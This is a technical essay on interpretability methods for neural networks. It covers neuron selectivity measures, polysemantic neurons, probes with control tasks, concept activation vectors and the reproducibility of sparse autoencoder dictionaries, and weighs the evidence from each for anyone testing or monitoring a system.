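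Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared this criterion with several others on about 5,200 neurons in AlexNet, using 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly. One popular alternative compares a neuron's mean activation for a category, μ, with its mean for everything else, μ′:

selectivity = (μ − μ′) / (μ + μ′)

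A neuron can have high selectivity for a concept and still be a poor detector of it. Suppose one photograph in a thousand shows a lamp, and a neuron's activation is 10 for 10% of the lamp photographs and 1% of the others, and 0 for the rest. Its mean activation is 1 for lamp photographs and 0.1 for the others, so its selectivity is 0.82 out of a possible 1. Yet the neuron misses 90% of the lamp photographs, and 99% of the photographs that activate it show something else.

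Gale and colleagues prefer a measure called informedness, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is only 0.09 for the lamp neuron, and 0.8 for the person neuron of the first section. By such measures, even the most selective neurons in AlexNet were poor detectors, with low hit rates, high false-alarm rates or both. The same was true of neurons in two later networks that other researchers had presented as object detectors. Both the selectivity formula and the share of the strongest 60 images made neurons look like much better detectors than they were.

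The test left out the photographs that the network misclassified, which made it easier for neurons to score well. But Gale and colleagues looked for neurons that match whole object categories, so an excellent wheel detector would fail as a detector of any one vehicle. The results are therefore strong evidence against neurons for "pedestrian" or "lorry", but weaker evidence against neurons for parts. A tester would also need more than a good informedness score, because the score doesn't depend on how common the concept is. The person neuron still scores 0.8 on the road where only 8% of the images it fires on show a person.

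### Can people predict a neuron?

Network Dissection gives a low score to any neuron whose concept is missing from its list. A prediction test avoids this, because people can learn from examples what a neuron responds to without having a word for it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran such a test with more than 1,900 online workers and 767 randomly chosen units from nine image classifiers. Each worker saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then had to decide which of two new photographs activated the unit more.

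Workers were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who knew the answer for 60% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would get the same score. The 80% is also a best case, because each pair came from the very top and very bottom of the unit's activation range. Performance fell dramatically when Zimmermann and colleagues used photographs with less extreme activations. Testers usually have to work with such photographs, because few camera images produce extreme activations.

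Workers predicted the units of newer networks no better than those of older ones, and they did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. The models ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and the models' accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. Some had trained on 400 million images instead of one million. In every model, synthetic images, which an algorithm adjusts to activate a unit as strongly as possible, helped workers less than real photographs did.

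Results for language models in the same year were much worse, and Cammarata recounts two of them. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, Steven Bills, Cammarata and colleagues explained neurons automatically and found about 1.7% interpretable by their most generous measure. These results persuaded many researchers to give up on neurons and train sparse autoencoders, separate models that rewrite activations as a few entries from a learned dictionary.

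### The cat-and-car neuron, reread

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in GoogLeNet, which interpretability researchers usually call InceptionV1. It responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 article *Zoom In* that helped make the neuron famous, now thinks the article misread the evidence. The Chinese journalist 高 (2026) explains why in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. The algorithm that makes synthetic images maximizes the neuron's activation, and the training data contain many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appear in the images. Cammarata's team kept the algorithm closer to the activations that real images cause, and also looked at what suppresses the neuron most. On this evidence, the neuron detects V-shaped outlines. It responds to foxes' pointed faces, flames and the jets of a fireboat as well as to cats and cars, and round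 things such as balls and wheels suppress it.

*Zoom In* also described a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for lack of space. After tracing and ablating the connections, the team concluded that the supposed dog neurons respond to things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, which can include both cars and dogs. Cammarata adds that no later part of the network uses the combination of neurons that the storage explanation requires, and knows of no other published circuit of that kind.

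The new readings also cover things that are neither cats nor cars, such as flames. But they are a little too easy to find, because two unrelated objects usually share some shape or pose, and a person who looks for it after seeing the responses has many candidates to choose from. A stronger test would fix the V-shape hypothesis first, have someone else collect new V-shaped and round things, and count how often the hypothesis fails, much as Gale and colleagues did with object categories.

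Even if the rereading is right, it does not help a tester who needs a car detector. A neuron that detects V shapes responds to cats, cars and flames. It is "clean" in Cammarata's sense because the things it responds to have something in common. The correspondence assumption also requires that common feature to be a concept from the requirements, and the requirements for a self-driving car are unlikely to mention V shapes.

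Cammarata blames the disorder in the late layers of InceptionV1 on flaws in its design and on weak tools. A version retrained with newer design elements, but with the same size and training data, had a last layer in which 99–100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original network. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones drew coarser distinctions, with one neuron for cars where a larger network has neurons for several kinds of car. They did not combine unrelated things, as the theory of superposition would suggest. In an extreme case, the team cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10, and one of the ten replaced about ten detectors for curves at different angles.

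This conflicts with the human prediction test, in which ConvNeXt did worse than GoogLeNet. The difference may come partly from the units, because Zimmermann and colleagues sampled from many layers and included the outputs of blocks that add their results to a running total, where no ReLU or similar function favours single neurons. Their workers also had only 18 example images for each unit and a handful of practice trials, while Cammarata spent many months studying neurons. It is hard to tell how much each of these explains. The retrained network is also a different network, and Cammarata reports that the original design still produces messy deep layers, which anyone testing a system built on that design has to deal with.

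*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the same network. It split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features and found curve detectors that had not shown up in any single neuron. 高 reports that in Cammarata's own comparison, features from sparse autoencoders responded to a several times broader range of things than the original neurons did.

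### Nine poles in ten

The ReLU neurons described so far never have a negative activation. A neuron in a current language model typically computes two weighted sums of its inputs, *g* and *u*, and multiplies them after passing the first through a smooth relative of the ReLU:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

If *g* is 2, the activation is about 5.3 when *u* is 3 and about −5.3 when *u* is −3. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. A negative activation therefore subtracts a multiple of the list instead of adding one. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and examines them separately.

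In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles (each neuron has two) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The 90% figure would probably be lower if it counted neurons instead of poles. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in 81% of neurons. Even those neurons could respond to two unrelated things, one at each pole, which is polysemanticity by the usual definition.

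Cammarata thinks most of the remaining oddities come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new functions that extend its earlier ones. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. Each step makes sense to somebody who follows the neuron through training, but somebody who sees only the finished neuron might count one function, two or three. A monitor that relied on the "iy" description would wrongly report those letters when the neuron responded to "do it yourself".

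The estimate also depends on whether weaker activations are included. Looking only at strong activations in a few smaller sets, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures nearer to 97%. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. Cammarata considers this broader range coherent and doesn't think any single score matters much. That is reasonable for somebody who wants to understand how networks are organised, but it matters a great deal to a tester whether an alarm called "Titanic" also goes off for steam engines.

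Not everybody accepts the general picture. Turner, Wu and Batson still treated neurons as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026). Linsefors takes a middle position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026). She expects models to squeeze extra features into the residual stream but not into the neurons, because doing it everywhere would create too much interference.

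### How many neurons a model needs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, supplied the measurements missing from Cammarata's essay. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The neurons in each layer of such a model form many groups, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token, the word fragment being processed. For every token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in the selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%.

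If the loss had been 2, that effect would lower the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%. The loss would rise by the same amount if 99 tokens in 100 were unaffected and the model gave the hundredth only about 1/330 of its previous probability. A tester would want to know whether the actual change is closer to a small drop across most tokens or a large drop on a few.

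Tigges and colleagues then traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the network do with its output, and grouped its firings into "modes" by the role they play. Some neurons were polysemantic even by this standard, but most had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all the effect. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

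AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. A model also used the description to estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the ablated neuron's activations with these estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

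The last test is the most impressive, because a description that only summarised familiar examples would help little in beating all of them. The 95% is easier to achieve than it sounds. Most random text has nothing to do with ships, so the description "ships" would pass even if the neuron responded only to shipwrecks. Passages about ships that don't sink would make a harder test.

A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied on 28 November. They took the 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed budget and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to stay within it. Of these models, 17 were dense, which means that they have no router and run all their neurons on every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5%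 in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose:

| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

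The share of neurons that are unexplained matters for a theory of how networks organise themselves, but the number matters to anyone who has to check them. If 2–4% of the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs were unexplained, roughly in line with Cammarata's estimate for a different model, about 6,000 to 11,000 unexplained neurons would be at work on every token.

inneratom-ai also point out that Tigges and colleagues left one part of their model alone. Besides the experts that the router selects, each layer has a shared expert that runs on every token. Counting its neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. If one ranks all the active neurons together and keeps the strongest, 12% are enough for the same loss. That is still a small share, and smaller than in the largest Gemma 3, so the correction weakens the claim of sparsity without overturning it.

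Another objection is that if a router sends an expert mostly one kind of token, that expert's neurons will look selective whatever they compute. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not repeated this test on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

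None of this tests whether 90% of poles have one main job, because a model can rely on few neurons per token even if each of them responds to a mix of unrelated things. inneratom-ai announced a labelling study of that claim in the same post. Until such a study is available, the 90% figure remains a preliminary estimate from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata and Tigges work.

### A network trained for readable neurons

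Developers can also build a network so that its neurons are more likely to be interpretable. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on simple children's stories. Each of its five layers has 8,192 neurons. For every token, the model keeps only the eight largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which forces each neuron to specialise.

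A language model described each neuron from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to sort 20 other passages, ten of which activated the neuron. Accuracy averaged 0.866 over 100 of the sparse model's neurons. An ordinary model that predicted the stories equally well scored 0.605, and one with as many neurons as the sparse model but no limit on how many could be active scored 0.667. Guessing would score 0.5, so a score of 0.866 is equivalent to knowing the answer for 73% of passages and guessing the rest, and 0.605 to knowing it for 21%. Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 neurons themselves and found an identifiable concept for each, such as loud noises, verbs of planning and the moral at the end of a story.

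Researchers also trained an ordinary layer to imitate a sparse one. Each neuron in the ordinary layer combined the work of about 150 sparse neurons. This directly shows that neurons can mix many features, in a case where the features are known in advance, and it is in tension with the view that networks short of space merely draw coarser distinctions. However, the setting is artificial because the ordinary layer had to copy a sparse one instead of finding its own solution.

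Within the range that Korznikov and colleagues tried, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required a layer only about 2.3 times as wide to predict equally well. It is unknown whether this holds beyond children's stories. The score still leans towards strong activations, because a passage's chance of being among the ten active ones was proportional to how strongly it activated the neuron.

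### Weak activations and rare modes

Most of these studies describe a neuron by what activates it strongly. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest range of activations accounts for a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. The inputs that cause the highest activations are often very different from those that cause lower ones, and don't reliably predict them. Tigges and colleagues, by contrast, report that neurons have most of their effect at extreme activations.

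The two findings may be compatible, because "the highest" can mean very different numbers of activations. Tigges and colleagues count everything above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd as extreme. That would be 600 million activations for a neuron that ran on every token in a collection of 10 billion. Somebody who names a neuron from its top 20 passages sees almost none of them. The influence could lie mostly in the top few percent and hardly at all in the top 20 passages.

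Rare modes cause a similar problem, however strongly they activate the neuron. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to "Colorado" and has a rare mode for "Tornado". Both words end in "ado", so one person might count a single job that extends to a second word, and another might count two unrelated jobs. Suppose the second mode makes up one in a thousand of the neuron's firings. A random sample of 20 firings would then have about a 2% chance of including it, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require roughly 3,000 firings. If "Tornado" activates the neuron more weakly than "Colorado" does, the highest-ranked examples may never include it.

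In a detection test where the neuron fires in half the passages, a description that mentions only Colorado would lose only about a twentieth of a percentage point by missing every tornado. That error is negligible if the description is meant to summarise what the neuron usually does. But if a monitor uses the neuron to recognise mentions of Colorado, it will be wrong on the tornado passages, and a tester could not tell this from the 95% accuracy.

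The choice of texts matters for the same reason. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes Goodfire's results but wants them repeated on gibberish, strings known to trigger strange behaviour, system prompts and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Ordinary text contains few of these, so even a very large sample could miss a mode that only a malicious prompt triggers. Agents that can write text to activate a neuron could help if they were asked to find inputs that activate it but do not fit its description.

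## Concepts read from combinations of neurons

A layer can represent a concept even when no single neuron in it does. In the network whose two neurons compute *p* + *v* and *p* − *v*, half their sum is *p*, the pedestrian signal. In a real network nobody knows the right combination in advance, so researchers search for it. Two common methods, probes and concept activation vectors, start from examples that people have labelled. A third, the sparse autoencoder, finds combinations without labels, and people name them afterwards.

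### What a probe can learn by itself

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled inputs through a finished network, records the activations h of one layer, and fits a classifier that predicts the label from h. The network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes

probabilities = softmax(Ah + b)

Here A has one row of weights per label, b holds one constant per label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two labels, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", this reduces to one direction and a threshold.

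In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) used linear probes to read the relation between two words. They took 1,000 pairs for each of four relations from a lexical database, added 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put each pair into neutral sentences. In the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, accuracy was 98% for antonyms such as "happy" and "sad" but only 74% for synonyms. Guessing would give about 20%. Picking the best layer slightly inflates these figures, but averages over all layers were still 91% and 72%.

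High accuracy could also mean that the probe learned the task itself. If h retains enough information to identify the input, a flexible probe with enough examples can learn any labelling, even a meaningless one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these tags in training, because Hewitt and Liang made them up afterwards.

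| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real tags. But the largest one learns the random tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and on the random tags its "selectivity". This use of the term is unrelated to whether a neuron responds to only one thing.

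Researchers disagree about how much this difference proves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats a large difference as a sign that the layer encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags reflects only the probe. It replaces the separate classifier with a trained prompt that gets the language model to produce the tags. This method got 74.5% of the random tags right, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones. A random tag depends only on the word it is assigned to, and a language model represents which word it is processing. A small difference may therefore mean that words are easy to identify from the layer, rather than that the probe is too powerful.

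Comparisons between layers have the same problem. Linear probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but the difference from the control was larger in the second, at 31.4 points, so which layer represents parts of speech better depends on the measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to send the labels to somebody who already has the activations. This count reflects how hard the task is to learn as well as the probe's errors.

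Control tasks are still in use, and some probes pass them easily. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for whether a running count was odd or even were right at least 99.97% of the time, compared with 50% for control probes. But a control tests only for the shortcut it was designed to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help it to answer directly. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could have done well by recognising position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

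A pedestrian probe might use the street as a shortcut. If the images come from 50 streets, some busy and some usually empty, a probe that recognises streets will often be right about pedestrians. A tester could give each street a random label and see whether the probe learns those labels too. It would be simpler to test the probe on streets left out of its training data. Diera and Scherp similarly kept the words in their test pairs out of the training pairs.

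### From example pictures to a direction

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, also use a linear classifier to estimate how a concept affects an output. To study stripes, an analyst collects a few dozen pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations the two sets produce in one layer. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets, scaled to length 1.

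The next step is to ask what a small move along *v* would do to the score for a class, such as "zebra". If f(x) is the list of activations for a picture x, and h is the zebra score as a function of those activations, the answer is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score rises with each activation. In a layer with two neurons, suppose the gradient is (3, −1) and *v* is (0.8, 0.6). Then S(x) = 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, so moving the activations by 0.1 in the direction of stripes raises the zebra score by about 0.18. Kim and colleagues compute S(x) for every zebra picture and report the TCAV score, which is the share of those pictures for which S(x) is positive.

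A random set of pictures also produces a vector, because in a layer with thousands of activations a flat boundary can separate almost any 60 points, such as thirty striped pictures and thirty random ones, into any two groups. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, "striped" passed this test for zebras, but "dotted" failed despite its high score.

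The test shows that a relation is consistent, but not that it is strong. If the 500 scores averaged 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the t-value would be about 3.4, well past the usual thresholds, even though stripes would raise the class score only slightly more often than they lowered it. The TCAV score also uses only the sign of each derivative, so a tiny positive derivative counts as much as a large one.

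The most convincing check used networks for which Kim and colleagues knew roughly what the answer should be. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in the image, and varied how often the captions were correct. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see which had relied on the text. The networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, regardless of how accurate the captions had been, but for cucumbers their reliance on the picture depended on caption accuracy. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns.

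TCAV has also helped explain why a network that graded diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate. The TCAV scores showed that the network gave weight to aneurysms in mild cases, although doctors associate aneurysms with a more severe grade.

A vector is only as specific as the pictures used to train it. When Kim and colleagues trained one on pictures of "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes. The vector seems to have picked up suits. As with the orange basketball, repeating the training with 500 new random sets won't reveal the problem, because the pictures of CEOs stay the same.

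### Fifteen vectors for one concept

A tester who intends to rely on a concept vector would want a second attempt to give much the same one. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, checked this in three object detectors and three image classifiers. They trained 15 vectors for each concept in each layer from different starting conditions and calculated

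stability = average F1 × average cosine

F1 combines the share of a concept's pictures that the vector detects with the share of its detections that are correct. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

In the first layer examined in the detector YOLOv5, vectors for the same concept that used every activation had an average cosine of 0.35, so two of them were typically about 70 degrees apart. The seventh layer is more troubling because its vectors classified well, with an F1 of 0.94, yet their average cosine was 0.66, which puts them about 48 degrees apart. Many directions can separate the same pictures, so accurate classification does not identify a single direction for a concept.

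Averaging the activations over all positions in the image raised stability in the first layer from 0.20 to 0.73, and the best layer reached 0.92. The best layers of the other five networks reached between 0.88 and 0.91, at different relative depths. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend at least 40 to 60 example pictures per concept. They also compared the ordinary derivative with a smoothed version that averages over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input. In every layer tested, the two agreed at least 90% of the time on whether a concept raised or lowered an output. The disagreements were concentrated in the earlier layers.

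The detector experiments were easier than detection in a real street scene would be. The concepts were heads, torsos and legs, cut out of photographs and pasted onto random noise. Each vector only had to distinguish its own concept from the other two, so a "head" vector could score well even if it also responded to footballs.

### A dictionary without labels

Probes and concept vectors can find only concepts that somebody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations alone. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to restore h:

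z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The function σ sets weak entries to zero. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the original layer, and together these directions form the dictionary. An entry of z says how strongly its direction is present in the current input. Training reduces the loss

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term measures the autoencoder's error in restoring the activations, and the second is a penalty that keeps most entries at zero. Suppose h = (3, 4). Two entries along the axes, with strengths 3 and 4, restore it exactly at a penalty of 7λ. One entry in the direction (0.6, 0.8), with strength 5, also restores it exactly, but at a penalty of 5λ. The penalty therefore favours dictionary directions that the activations often take. Some versions drop the penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the largest entries.

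The resulting entries often look like concepts. Researchers have found entries for DNA sequences, legal terms, colours and objects. But the loss does not measure whether entries match human concepts, so the entries that lower it may not be ones a person would name. Suppose "pedestrian" and "crossing" have directions at right angles and both are present at strength 1. Separate entries add 2λ to the loss, while a single entry pointing halfway between them has strength 1.41 and adds 1.41λ. If the two often occur together, the autoencoder can lower its loss by giving the combination its own entry. The "pedestrian" entry may then stay off for people on crossings.

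Something similar happens in language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes how an entry for words starting with L may fail to respond to "lion" when "lion" has its own entry. Someone who named the first entry from its examples would have no reason to expect this gap.

### Readable entries from random networks

Dictionaries have tens of thousands of entries, so language models usually describe the entries and score the descriptions, as they do for neurons. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* whether a good score is evidence that the network has learned something. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and made versions with random weights, which cannot predict text. They trained autoencoders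 on both the trained and random versions, using 100 million tokens, with 64 times as many entries as the layer has activations and 32 entries active at a time.

For each of 100 entries sampled from each dictionary, a language model received the entry's description and passages with certain words marked, and had to decide whether those words had activated the entry. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the random versions scored noticeably lower. Scores were near chance only in a control where each word received new random numbers every time it appeared.

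A network with random weights still turns the same word into the same numbers, so its dictionary can have an entry for "small" or "papers" that is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each entry's activation was spread over different words. In trained networks this spread increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks it tended to be lower and did not grow in the same way. Heap and colleagues conclude that the average score does not capture this difference, and they explicitly do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks. They also mention earlier work on chess, in which dictionaries from trained networks were considerably better than those from random ones.

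A high score therefore shows that an entry follows some regularity in the text. To conclude that this is a result of the network's training, a tester needs to compare the score with one from a randomised copy of the network, which is easy to make.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. These partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 for detecting known concepts, compared with 0.72. The close scores are weaker evidence against trained autoencoders than they seem, because some of the partly random dictionaries were not very random. In one version, training could move each direction up to 37 degrees from its random start, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that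 start.

In their other experiment, which is harder to explain away, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, with about 20 present at a time. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation, which would normally be a decent result. Yet three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones, and the best design recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, the best design recovered 99.9%, so the outcome depends heavily on the data. Nobody knows which of these settings is closer to a real network.

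### Do two runs find the same dictionary?

Autoencoders start training from random weights, so researchers can train two on the same activations and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose paired the entries of two such dictionaries. Each entry has one direction for reading the activations and another for reconstructing them, and they counted a pair as shared if both directions matched with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their 32,768 entries for a layer of a small Pythia model, and 30% of their 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B.

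Even after nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of a typical dictionary's entries had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That is roughly 11,500 entries per run, so pooling the nine dictionaries would give over 100,000 entries that appeared only once. Many of these are meaningful. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. A dictionary used as a checklist would therefore differ substantially from run to run.

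Later results are more favourable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. An average entry had a counterpart in about 75% of the other runs. Most entries reappeared either nearly always or almost never, and the stable ones accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activations. The unstable ones were rarer and responded more often to fragments of words or punctuation. Together, the unstable entries covered much the same subspace in each run, but each run divided it up differently, which is a smaller-scale version of the ambiguity of the mixing matrix Q.

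Removing the unstable entries had only a modest effect on the model's average prediction. This is reassuring about ordinary text but much less so about rare inputs, because an unstable entry is active on an average of 0.18% of tokens and so can't change the average prediction much.

Results outside language also vary. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes. In the first layer, over 80% of the smaller dictionary's entries also appeared in the larger one, but where agreement was weaker, only 55–65% did. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35 between matched entries in networks that solve physics equations.

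Better training may remove much of the disagreement between runs. A standard autoencoder computes z in one pass, but Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, search for the best z for each input separately, then update the dictionary. In 16 artificial settings, this recovered the known directions almost perfectly, including where the usual designs failed. On real vision and language models, it improved agreement between runs by 17.6% for the dictionaries and 35.9% for the activations of their entries, relative to the average of six other methods. A monitor depends on the activations at least as much as on the dictionary, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the activations are often unstable even when the dictionary is stable.

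*Position* (2025) argues that researchers should make agreement between runs a priority. In the artificial data of Choi and colleagues, methods whose runs agreed also tended to recover the true directions, and the correlation between the two was 0.90 for the dictionaries. But those data were sums of a few directions. If real activations are not, or if pedestrians and crossings nearly always appear together, every run could produce the same misleading dictionary entry.

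### Better labels for the same entries

Some of the poor results for dictionaries may be due to the names given to the entries rather than the entries themselves. An earlier benchmark found that switching on dictionary entries was a worse way to make a model write about a topic than several simple methods. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) replaced the automatic descriptions with labels from data, matching entries to the tags that users had put on posts in online forums. With these labels, the entries steered a Gemma 2 model nearly as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but less well than asking in the prompt. The result covers only the 50 best matches per forum, so it shows that good entries exist but is little evidence about typical ones.

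*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) calculates which words an entry makes more likely from the weights, without using example texts. In two Gemma 2 models, 24% and 26% of entries made a coherent group of words more likely, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Those shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose by inspection. The remaining entries may still be useful, since some may direct the model's attention from one word to another, but they are a reason to doubt that every entry has a meaning that can be named.

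### Four requirements for a concept

How much agreement would justify the statement that a network encodes a concept? Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, set four requirements:

- A small number of concepts should account for the output on any one input.
- The same concepts should serve for different inputs of the same category.
- Different networks trained for the same task should have similar concepts.
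- A concept should consistently push the output towards the same category.

Li and Zhang apply these to combinations of input parts, not to hidden features. The effect of a combination is what its parts contribute jointly, beyond their separate contributions. For two words, it is

I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

where *v* is the network's output with the other words masked. Suppose a network scores how strongly a sentence suggests a beginner, and gives 2.0 for "green hand", 0.1 for "green" alone, 0.2 for "hand" alone and 0 for neither. The joint effect is 1.7. Adding the separate effects of 0.1 and 0.2 gives back the output of 2.0, and a longer version of the formula does the same for any number of parts. Because the sum always works out, it proves nothing about concepts, which is why Li and Zhang wanted further requirements.

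Researchers found that about 20 to 80 combinations per input had an appreciable effect, and these largely carried over between inputs and between networks. They also found exceptions, such as networks that had collapsed into simple linear models.

The requirements are useful for judging hidden features too. A sparse autoencoder meets the first almost automatically, because its training forces most entries to zero. The third is much harder to meet, since two dictionaries from the same network may share only 30% of their entries. None of the four requires that a person can recognise the concept. In a network that classified 3D shapes, the combination of handle, front wheel and front frame usually lowered the score for "motorbike". This combination might be a stable part of how the network works, but it isn't a concept anyone would put in a requirement.

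### Information that is present but unused

A probe that passes its controls on new data shows that a layer contains information about a concept in a form that is easy to read. The network may still not use that information, as with the spare pedestrian neuron whose outgoing weights are zero. Diera and Scherp switched dictionary entries on and off and measured the effect on their probe, but were careful to make no claim about the model's output. A concept activation vector comes closer to showing that the network uses a concept, because its derivative involves the output. But the derivative describes a small hypothetical step, and real images may never move the activations in that direction alone.

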